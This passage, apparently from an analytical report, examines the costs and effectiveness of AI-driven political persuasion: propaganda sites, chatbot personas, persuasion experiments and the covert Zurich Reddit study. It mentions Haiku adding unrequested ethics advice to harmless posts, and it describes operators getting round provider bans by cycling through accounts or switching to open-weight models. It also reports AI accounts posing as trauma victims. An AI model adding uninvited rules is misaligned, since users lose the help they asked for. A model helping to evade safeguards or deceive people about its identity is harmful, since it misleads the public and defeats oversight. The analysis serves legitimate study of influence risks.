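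Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, and Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out other changes to the operation at the same time, such as hiring.

To measure breadth, the researchers used a statistical method that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each topic an article contains. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is low if the article sticks to one topic and high if it mixes several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when they repeated the analysis with different numbers of topics. But this measures how mixed a typical article is, and a site could cover more subjects without any one article becoming more mixed. The change in sources is more direct evidence of breadth.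 The model could translate Russian state media and add a partisan slant to mainstream reports, so the operators no longer depended on outlets that already wrote the way they wanted. Articles about guns and crime also became more common, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

In a test of persuasiveness, 880 Americans read articles about the invasion of Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published afterwards. Readers of both sets agreed with an article's main claim more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only 20 articles, the experiment cannot rule out a modest loss of persuasiveness. It also measures only the effect of reading an article, not whether people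 would choose to read one, because the participants had already agreed to.

These results do not test Musser's estimate of the saving. The site had been copying its articles, which is even cheaper than having a model write them, and Wack and colleagues do not know what either method cost. The operators gained a higher volume of text that had the slant they wanted and that a search engine could not match to its source. The rewritten articles were about as good as text that professional outlets had published.

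### Nobody checks a chatbot's replies

The saving Musser describes depends on a person discarding bad drafts before publication, each of which costs a few cents. A person can also make the published articles more persuasive. In an experiment with GPT-3, *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* (2024) found that the model's articles persuaded readers more when a fluent English speaker edited the instructions, selected the best output, or did both.

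In a conversation, a bad draft goes to the target unless someone checks it first. An operator could have staff approve every reply, but at the wages Musser uses, that would add about 53 cents to a chat with six tweet-length replies, roughly ten times the five cents spent on inference. Checking longer replies would cost more. The target would also wait longer for each answer, and the operator would again need more staff to run more conversations.

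A model that produces one usable draft in four is useless for chat without a checker. Replies have to be nearly faultless, because a single bad one can end the relationship. The table shows the chance of completing a whole exchange without a mistake that exposes the operation, assuming mistakes are independent.

| Replies that are safe to send | Chat of 6 replies | Friendship of 200 replies |
|---|---|---|
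| 95% | 74% | Almost none |
| 99% | 94% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

Musser's approach extends to this choice. Let *q* be the share of replies that are safe and *D* the damage from one that isn't. Even if a checker would catch every mistake, leaving the replies unchecked is cheaper when:

(1 − q) × D < w/(αL)

The right-hand side averages about 9 cents. If a mistake only loses a contact worth $10, the operator can do without a checker as long as fewer than about one reply in 110 goes wrong. If a mistake exposes a network worth $10,000, the limit is about one in 110,000.

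Mistakes that would ruin a chat can do little harm on a website. DC Weekly published its model's notes and kept going for more than two months, and the operators soon set up similar sites after the BBC's report. In a chat, a supposed friend who suddenly explained that the message above favours Republicans would be much more likely to lose the target's trust.

A reply can be too weak to be useful without exposing the operator, because people send each other dull messages all the time. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that small open-weight models kept their invented personalities remarkably stable, but warned that the same consistency could help investigators identify them. The operator could also present the chatbot openly as a chatbot. A mistake would then make it less convincing but reveal nothing, although people may be less willing to befriend it.

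Scammers can limit the risk of chatbot mistakes by saving human staff for the later stages of a scam, as insiders at the romance-scam compounds expected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that used a chatbot receptionist to greet strangers and brought in staff once they moved to Telegram. If the chatbot made a mistake, the agency lost only a target who had not yet paid anything.

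### Bans, refusals and open-weight models in 2026

Refusals lower *p* more for some clients than for others. Quelle and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, promoted 96 percent of harmless political claims and 67 percent of state-linked ones, but only 18 percent of accurate claims critical of China. It would be unreliable for a campaign against Beijing, but much less so for one against Kyiv. Caution also inconveniences honest customers, since Haiku often added unrequested advice on journalistic ethics to harmless posts.

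When a model refuses a request, operators often take the work elsewhere. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports also asked it to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT declined, but the status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it and that the wider programme ran AI models on its own computers. Discussing surveillance, Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that the company had seen operators turn to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction. Propagandists have the same option. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined the texts of one influence campaign and concluded that models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family had most likely written them.

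Operators who stay with commercial models seem to treat bans as a running cost. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a fake-news producer in Bangladesh who went through 29 Claude accounts while generating at least 3,300 headlines, stories and image descriptions. Even if every change of account had followed a ban, the producer would have been banned less than once per 100 outputs, at a total cost of about $190 using Musser's figure of $6.84 per ban. The true rate was probably lower, because the extra accounts also got around usage limits.

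However, being caught can now cost an operator far more than an hour of labour. Anthropic passes the web addresses and account names it finds to other companies, and publishes many of them. One French advertising agency had built about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts before Anthropic traced them to a single customer. If replacing such a network cost $5,000, a one-in-20,000 chance of detection per draft would cancel the whole saving from using the model. That risk gives operators a strong reason to use open-weight models, which leave no records with a provider (*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, 2026).

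Being banned from a commercial model is also more expensive for an operator who runs chats. An operator who writes posts can finish them the next day, but a persona that stops answering may lose everyone it was talking to. If it lost 500 people, the operator would lose about $1,800 of advertising, at $3.63 per person. Running the model privately removes the risk of a ban from the model, although the platform can still delete the persona. Operators who run chats therefore have more reason than those who write posts to avoid commercial models, even if an open-weight model makes a few more mistakes.

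## Whether conversation and tailoring persuade more than a fixed message

Paying more to reach someone by chat, or to tailor a message to them, makes sense only if the chat or tailoring persuades them more than a fixed message would. Researchers have tested both conversation and tailoring, but several compared a tailored conversation with a generic text, so it is unclear which feature made the difference.

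### A nine-minute chat against a 200-word message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they conducted three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

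Some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of chatting with it. Compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade, GPT-4o's static message moved opinions by 6.1 points and its conversations moved them by 8.8. In a direct comparison, the conversations moved opinions 2.9 points more than the message (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 4.4). GPT-4.5's static message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and its conversations moved them 3.6 points more (2.6 to 4.7). For both models, conversation was about 50 percent more persuasive than the static message.

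The conversation also took much longer. Most adults can read 200 words in about a minute, so the message produced six points in a minute, and the conversation took eight more minutes to add about three. An operator who can get only limited attention from people might prefer to have nine people read the message than to have one person go through the conversation.

### The gap a month later

The researchers asked participants in the first experiment for their opinions again after a month. The supplement to the paper gives the results for both formats, with confidence intervals in brackets:

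| Effect of GPT-4o, in points | Straight afterwards | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) |
| Static message | 6.1 (5.0 to 7.2) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) |

The conversation kept 36 percent of its effect and the static message kept about half, so the conversation's advantage had almost vanished. The later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting advantage of about a point. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimate that the gap shrank by 2.8 points (0.5 to 5.2), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

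Newer models have a larger immediate effect, but it fades too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, they contacted their participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Nobody in these experiments read a static message, so the results can't show whether its effect would have faded as much.

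Timing therefore matters to an operator. A chat the day before an election might keep most of its advantage over a short text until the vote, but a chat a month earlier might do no better than the text. An operator could keep talking to the same person, for example through a persona that befriends them, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that researchers still need to test repeated conversation.

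### An experiment where talking added nothing

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation even straight afterwards. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with a total of 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and the other about politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 tried to change people's minds in one of four ways:

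- a single generic message
- a single message written for that person
- a six-turn conversation in which the model made arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked about the person's own experiences and conflicting beliefs

Other participants went into control groups. Nearly all the treatments moved opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 points, and the generic message did about as well as the argumentative conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. The researchers also gave the conversational model the person's background details, so if talking and tailoring each helped, the group that talked to it should have moved furthest.

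The sample was too small to reveal a one-point gap, but the researchers calculate that they would probably have detected a two-point gap, so the British gap of about three points should have shown up. The American chats lasted a few minutes at most, which may have left less room for argument. The researchers also told the model to imitate the way ordinary citizens argue, and they picked two bitterly divisive subjects. Any of these factors, or the older model, could explain the difference. Because the two studies differed in all of them at once, there is no way to tell which mattered.

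### Talking, or just more text?

A conversation usually contains far more text than a 200-word message. Conversation's advantage in the British study might come from that extra material, in which case an operator could get the same result with a longer article. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did not test this directly, because they gave no participants a static text as long as a chat.

Several results suggest that much of the persuasive effect comes from information. The same researchers randomly assigned their models one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens sympathetically and shares personal stories. The motivational interview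 in the American experiments fits this pattern, since the model offered no new information in it.

But extra facts probably don't account for the whole gap. When the British researchers compared the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which would account for only 1.7 of the 2.9 points even if the static message had contained none. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o may have made more claims than the average model, but some of the gap may come from answering what the person said.

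In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted some models to the pace and length of champion debaters' replies. These models took a minute and a half to send about 55 words, instead of sending 294 words almost instantly. This cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the effect from roughly 14 points to 10, no better than that of debaters who had practised against the AI. Still, the restricted models moved people further with about 350 words per conversation than the 200-word messages had in the earlier experiments. The comparison is loose because the models, issues and participants were different.

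The slower models also better indicate what a covert operator could achieve. A persona that claims to be a retired teacher in Ohio cannot believably send 300 words of evidence within a second. It has to type like a person, which reduces its persuasive effect by almost a third. Participants did rate the restricted models as more human.

An operator could avoid this problem by telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Suspicion of bias is a bigger problem. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested three-round conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and found that it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that openly belongs to a campaign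 would presumably be suspected of bias.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The models that made the most claims also had a larger share of inaccurate ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had another AI system check 466,769 claims against web searches, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. It rated 81 percent of all the claims as accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies.

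They also estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the most effective model, instructions and training. Such a chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who began by disagreeing. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with roughly one in the average chat.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and there is little sign that they help persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An operator arguing for something true therefore gains nothing by telling the chatbot to lie, although the chatbot will still make mistakes.

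Those mistakes may do the operator little harm. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Fact-checkers and rival campaigns rarely see a private chat, so a false claim that the participant doesn't notice will probably go uncorrected.

Operators who avoid commercial models can get much of the same persuasive power from a small one. The British researchers had a version of Llama that runs on a laptop write 12 possible replies at every turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Running the models is cheap, but the researchers trained the second one on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions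 before and after. An operator would need to collect similar data or get it from someone else.

### Moving votes

The results so far are average shifts in opinion, not counts of people who changed sides. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also asked people how they would vote, which brings their results closer to the number an operator needs.

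In each of three national elections, a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. The researchers then compared people who had talked with opposing chatbots:

| Election | Candidate | Extra support after talking with the candidate's chatbot instead of the rival's, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
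| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These figures are larger than what one operator would gain, because each is the difference between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions. Comparing answers before and after the conversation, Harris gained 2.1 points from the chatbot that argued for her, and Trump gained 1.4 from the one that argued for him. In Canada, Carney gained 5.0 and Poilievre 7.2.

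The American effects may have been smaller because most voters already knew a great deal about Harris and Trump. That would fit earlier research on human persuaders, which found that voters change their views more when they learn about candidates they know less well. It also suggests that an operator could expect larger effects in an obscure race than in a presidential one. Facts also helped chatbots persuade people about candidates. When Lin and colleagues told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, his gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

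*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect lasted for more than a month and that the effects were much larger than those usually found for political advertisements, but the advertising figures come from other studies with other voters. The experiments had no group that read a fixed message, so they show that conversation can shift votes but not how much of the shift required a conversation. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is hard to say whether a disguised chatbot would do better or worse.

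### What personal data adds

For years the main fear about political messaging was tailoring. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, became notorious for using data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements in 2016. In 2024, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* described the concern that language models would mass-produce highly tailored messages with little human involvement.

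Experiments published in 2024 produced conflicting results on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people gave higher ratings to AI-written messages that matched their personality or politics. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky reported a similar result for political messages matched to personality. But Hackenburg and Margetts measured how GPT-4's messages affected people's political views, and found that messages using the reader's data were no more persuasive than messages without it.

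The two sides had measured different things. Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message was and how much they would pay or donate. People can admire a message without changing their minds, and Bai and colleagues warn in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) that a more appealing message is not necessarily more persuasive. Matz and colleagues also compared messages that suited the reader with messages written for the opposite type of person. A conservative will prefer a conservative appeal to a liberal one, but an operator needs to know whether the tailored appeal works better than a good message written for everybody.

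The most precise estimate of how much tailoring adds comes from the 2025 British experiments. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The researchers trained others on these details plus nine facts such as age, gender and party. Across all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 a longer list, including religion, income, occupation and home city, but the resulting messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

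One reason may be that a chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what the person types, but this can't explain why tailored static messages did no better than generic ones. A simpler explanation is that a strong argument moves most people by similar amounts, so picking a different one for each reader would gain little.

Two debate experiments seem to show the opposite. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate online against another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81 percent higher odds of increasing agreement than a human without it (confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). If the human had a 50 percent chance of increasing agreement, GPT-4 would have a chance of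 about 64 percent. GPT-4 without the information also did better than humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the two effects could still be close in size.

In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people each went through four debates with GPT-4o-mini and two static arguments. The most effective debater used the participant's demographic details and personality scores as well as invented statistics. It shifted people towards its side in 51 percent of debates, compared with 32 percent for a static argument written by a human. With 33 trials of each kind, a simple calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for that 19-point gap of about minus 4 to plus 42 points. Because this debater combined conversation, tailoring and fabrication, the comparison can't show which of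 them helped.

### Tailored advertisements on Meta

All of these participants had agreed to take part in a study. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues instead bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. Three language models wrote advertisements for newspaper articles on non-political subjects such as travel and culture. The researchers chose the best advertisements for one article and showed them to four British audiences: women, men, young adults and people over 55. Each audience saw five versions. One had only a picture, one had generic text, and three had text tailored to the group's way of speaking, to themes associated with it, or to the parts of the article most likely to interest it.

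The tailored versions did not attract significantly more likes, comments, shares or saves than the generic one, and some did worse with particular groups. The study measured engagement, not opinions, and the messages were tailored to broad groups rather than individuals. Meta's software chose which members of each audience saw each version, so the comparison was not truly random.

The researchers then asked people from the same groups which advertisements they found appealing. Their answers did not match what had happened on the platform. When asked what their peers would like, older adults favoured the one approach that had significantly reduced engagement in their own age group. This is another reason to be cautious about experiments that rely on ratings.

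Meta's system generally rated the tailored advertisements as more cost-efficient, and suitable wording could shift delivery towards the intended audience by up to 8 percent without any targeting instructions. In terms of the receive-accept model, tailoring may help a message reach the right people even if it does not make them more likely to accept it.

The experiments differ so much in what they compared that their headline results are easy to misread:

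| Experiment | What it compared | Result | Does it isolate tailoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Messages matched to the reader's politics, and mismatched ones | Higher ratings for matched messages (standardised effect 0.18, interval 0.03 to 0.33) | No, there was no generic message |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Chats with and without personal data | 0.4 points more (0.2 to 0.6) | Yes |
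| Argyle and colleagues | Tailored and generic messages | No clear difference | Yes |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 with personal data, and human debaters | 81% higher odds (26% to 161%) | No |
| Timm and colleagues | Tailored debate with invented statistics, and a human-written text | 51% against 32% | No |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | Tailored and generic advertisements | No significant gain in engagement | Partly, since Meta chose who saw them |

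An operator might know things about a person that no researcher would be allowed to use. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria had such knowledge, but used it to choose targets and offer them money rather than to word an argument. Argyle and colleagues accept that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person might matter more than demographics. But on present evidence, personal data is not worth paying much for if the operator only wants to improve a political argument.

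### How much more a conversation is worth

Direct comparisons suggest that, for people who attend to both, a conversation's immediate effect is between 1 and 1.5 times that of a static message. At the top of the British interval for GPT-4o, the ratio would be about 1.7. It is about 2 if the newest models' 14 points are compared with the six or seven points of the older static messages, but newer models would presumably write better static messages too. After a month, the best estimate of the ratio is close to 1.

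These differences are all far smaller than the one in the first section's invented example, where a chat was a hundred times as persuasive as a post. A gap that large would have to come mostly from attention. Researchers pay people to read their messages, whereas most people scroll past a post. If someone who read the example's post carefully would move by 3.3 points, two-thirds as much as a chat participant, then the post's average effect of 0.05 points implies that only about one viewer in 67 reads it carefully. The hundredfold gap is then a factor of 67 from attention multiplied by a factor of 1.5 from conversation.

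This gives an operator a simple limit on what to spend:

most worth paying per chat = cost of one careful reader × (effect of the chat ÷ effect of reading)

Each view in the example cost one cent in total, so reaching one careful reader cost 67 cents, and a chat was worth up to $1 to the operator. If the operator cares about opinions a month later, and both effects fade as they did in the British experiment, a chat is worth only up to about 73 cents. The chats in the example cost $2.50 each, more than either amount.

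## What it costs to bring a person into a conversation

The $2.50 is an invented figure. In early 2025 Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and four colleagues bought advertisements to find out what a political chat costs. The advertising and inference costs per conversation quoted earlier come from their study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But video advertisements would be cheaper if, in real use, they kept 3 percent of the effect they have in an experiment, instead of the 1 percent the researchers assumed.

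### Chatbots against campaign videos

The researchers first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The first, in December 2024, was about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself either as an AI or as a human. A control group watched an unrelated video.

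The chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video moved them by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human, so a covert operator would not have made it more persuasive by lying about that.

The second experiment, in March 2025, used a newer model and replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The table shows how much each method raised support for the position it promoted, in percentage points.

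| Position | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, the advertisements and the chats did not differ in the share of people they persuaded. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better. They also took a minute at most, while a chat could last more than eight minutes.

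### Three recruitment tests

Participants in those experiments had to watch or chat. To see what it costs to attract people who don't have to, the researchers tried three methods.

In February 2025, $199.74 worth of Meta advertisements invited people to talk with a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts. Of the 650 people who clicked, only 55 typed anything. Each of those 55 conversations cost $3.63 in advertising and about five cents in inference.

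In March the researchers offered a $1 gift card. This attracted 248 people, but 59 percent of them said nothing to the chatbot, and many presumably only wanted the gift card. They spent $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on gift cards, and got 102 conversations.

The third method was to recruit through Prolific, which cost about $2.39 per conversation, including the participant's payment, the website's fees and inference.

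To calculate the cost per persuaded voter from these prices, the researchers assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of five percentage points, roughly what remained after five weeks in the first experiment. At that rate, an operator would need 20 conversations to persuade one person.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter (÷ 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
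| Meta advertisement with a $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the published version gives a range of $48 to $75 and reaches the same conclusions.

These figures are rough. With only 55 conversations, chance could put the first estimate anywhere between about $57 and $97. The researchers also counted a conversation even if the person typed only one message, whereas the typical participant in their experiments sent four. Only 73 people in the gift card test typed at least two messages. Counting only their conversations raises the cost to $3.67 each, or $73 per persuaded voter, and the gift card no longer saves any money. The researchers also describe the result as votes, but they had asked people about a policy, not a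 candidate.

### Why video advertisements came out at $100

For the comparison, the researchers chose YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Political practitioners said these cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or five cents per view. The video's lasting effect in the experiment was also about five points, but people at home can look away from an advertisement or talk over it. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would remain in a real campaign. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

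The researchers used the lowest answer. One percent of five points is 0.05 points, or 0.0005, and five cents divided by 0.0005 is $100. They defended this choice by noting that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

If *f* is the share of the effect that survives for advertisements and *g* is the share that survives for chats, then:

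cost per voter persuaded by advertisement = $1 ÷ *f*

cost per voter persuaded by chat = $48 to $74 ÷ *g*

| Share of the effect that survives | Advertisement | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chat 100% (the study) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chat 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| Advertisement 1%, chat 14% | $100 | $341 to $526 |

Chats are cheaper only in the first row. To beat advertisements, they would have to keep at least 48 times as large a share of their effect as advertisements do.

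Chats probably keep more of their measured effect than advertisements do. Someone who types a reply has almost certainly read the message, while an unskippable advertisement can play with nobody watching. The experts were also asked only about advertisements, so applying their 14 percent to chats is a guess. However, assuming that chats keep 100 percent is too generous. The researchers compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta, so applying an effect measured on the Prolific group to the Meta group probably exaggerates what the Meta chats achieved.

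Google's own figures for the price of advertisements were $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the $50 that practitioners reported. At Google's prices, persuading a voter with advertisements costs $5 to $16, even if only 1 percent of their effect survives. Chatbots are therefore cheaper only if the lowest expert estimate is combined with the higher of the two price estimates.

Both choices favour the chatbot, which is reasonable in a study meant to assess how dangerous chatbots could be. Its main conclusion was that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods. Less favourable assumptions strengthen that conclusion but undermine the headline claim that chatbots are cheaper.

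### Cheaper computation and better models

Inference made up only 1.4 percent of the $3.68, so free computation would cut the cost per persuaded voter from $73.60 to $72.60. If twice as many of the 650 people who clicked had typed something, that cost would have fallen to about $37. An operator therefore has more to gain from a better opening line than from a cheaper model.

A more persuasive model lowers the cost per persuaded voter more than a cheaper model does. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the tuition test in August 2025 with four newer models. On average the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If that advantage of about 50 percent lasted, chats would cost $32 to $49 per persuaded voter, which is still more than advertisements that kept 14 percent of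 their effect. The experiment measured opinions only immediately after the chat, so the advantage may not last.

### How many people will talk

A low price is of limited use if the operator runs out of people. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500, and the operator would then have to find people elsewhere.

Meta has a much larger audience, but few of its users want to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the gift card advertisement, 73 (under 1%) typed at least two messages. The researchers calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. That would cost about $4.2 million at the gift card test's prices.

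YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. On the researchers' assumptions, the video would persuade 21,000 of them. The Meta advertisement would persuade nearly as many, about 18,600, if it were shown to the same number of people. But if 14 percent of the video's effect survived, the video would persuade 294,000.

The Meta projection also assumes that the next 130 million people respond as readily as the first 8,253. The researchers warn that the projection may be an upper limit because a university ran the advertisements, and people respond more to universities than to most other sponsors. A covert operator would have to use a trusted organisation's name or accept fewer replies.

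### Replying to people who are already talking

An operator could avoid advertising by finding people who already want to talk, as the Chinese studio did with its dating apps. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. They described the experiment in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software first removed posts that required knowledge of recent events, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply:

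- a generic reply, for which the models saw only the post
- a personalised reply, for which another model had guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments
- a reply from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past

The system wrote 16 drafts of each post, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content before an account posted it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes to make the account look more human.

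| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on earlier winners | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

According to the summary, the personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of the forum's users, and nobody on the forum suspected the accounts of using AI. Guessing the poster's personal details made no clear difference, as in most of the experiments on tailoring.

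The gap between AI and human replies is harder to interpret. The researchers assigned the three kinds of AI reply at random, but the human figure comes from ordinary users who chose which posts to answer and when, and a quick reply has less competition. According to the summary, which gives no details, the result holds after adjusting for timing and topic. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because they dropped posts that were later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size and none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the overall rate for AI would fall to about 7 percent.

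Awarding a delta is also a courtesy in a forum whose members come to have their views challenged. It shows that the poster publicly acknowledged some change of mind, but not how large the change was or whether it lasted.

The experiment involved very little conversation. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost always replied only once. Any persuasion therefore came from a single well-chosen message of about 226 words, addressed to someone who had asked for one.

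False identities may have helped. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic past, in 43 percent of comments. About 65 percent of comments appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have. The released comments don't show which of the three kinds each belongs to, so outsiders cannot use them to check the summary's comparisons.

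For an operator, this kind of recruitment is nearly free but reaches few people. Even if 17 percent of all 1,061 posters had changed their minds, that would be only about 180 people in four months. A covert campaign would also have to find posts on its own subject, whereas the Zurich accounts answered questions about anything from teachers' pay to supermarket chicken.

### The objections to the Zurich experiment

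The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed users on April 26. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that users would no longer trust that they were debating people, and the forum depends on that trust.

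The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. The second point is plausible, since people might well answer a labelled bot differently, but it doesn't explain why the researchers could not ask the moderators first. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national commission on biomedical ethics, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants have to know about a study's risks even when they are low.

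The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that after Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published. The summary is therefore the only account of the results, and the high delta rates are weaker evidence than a full paper with data would be.

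### Readers who never join in

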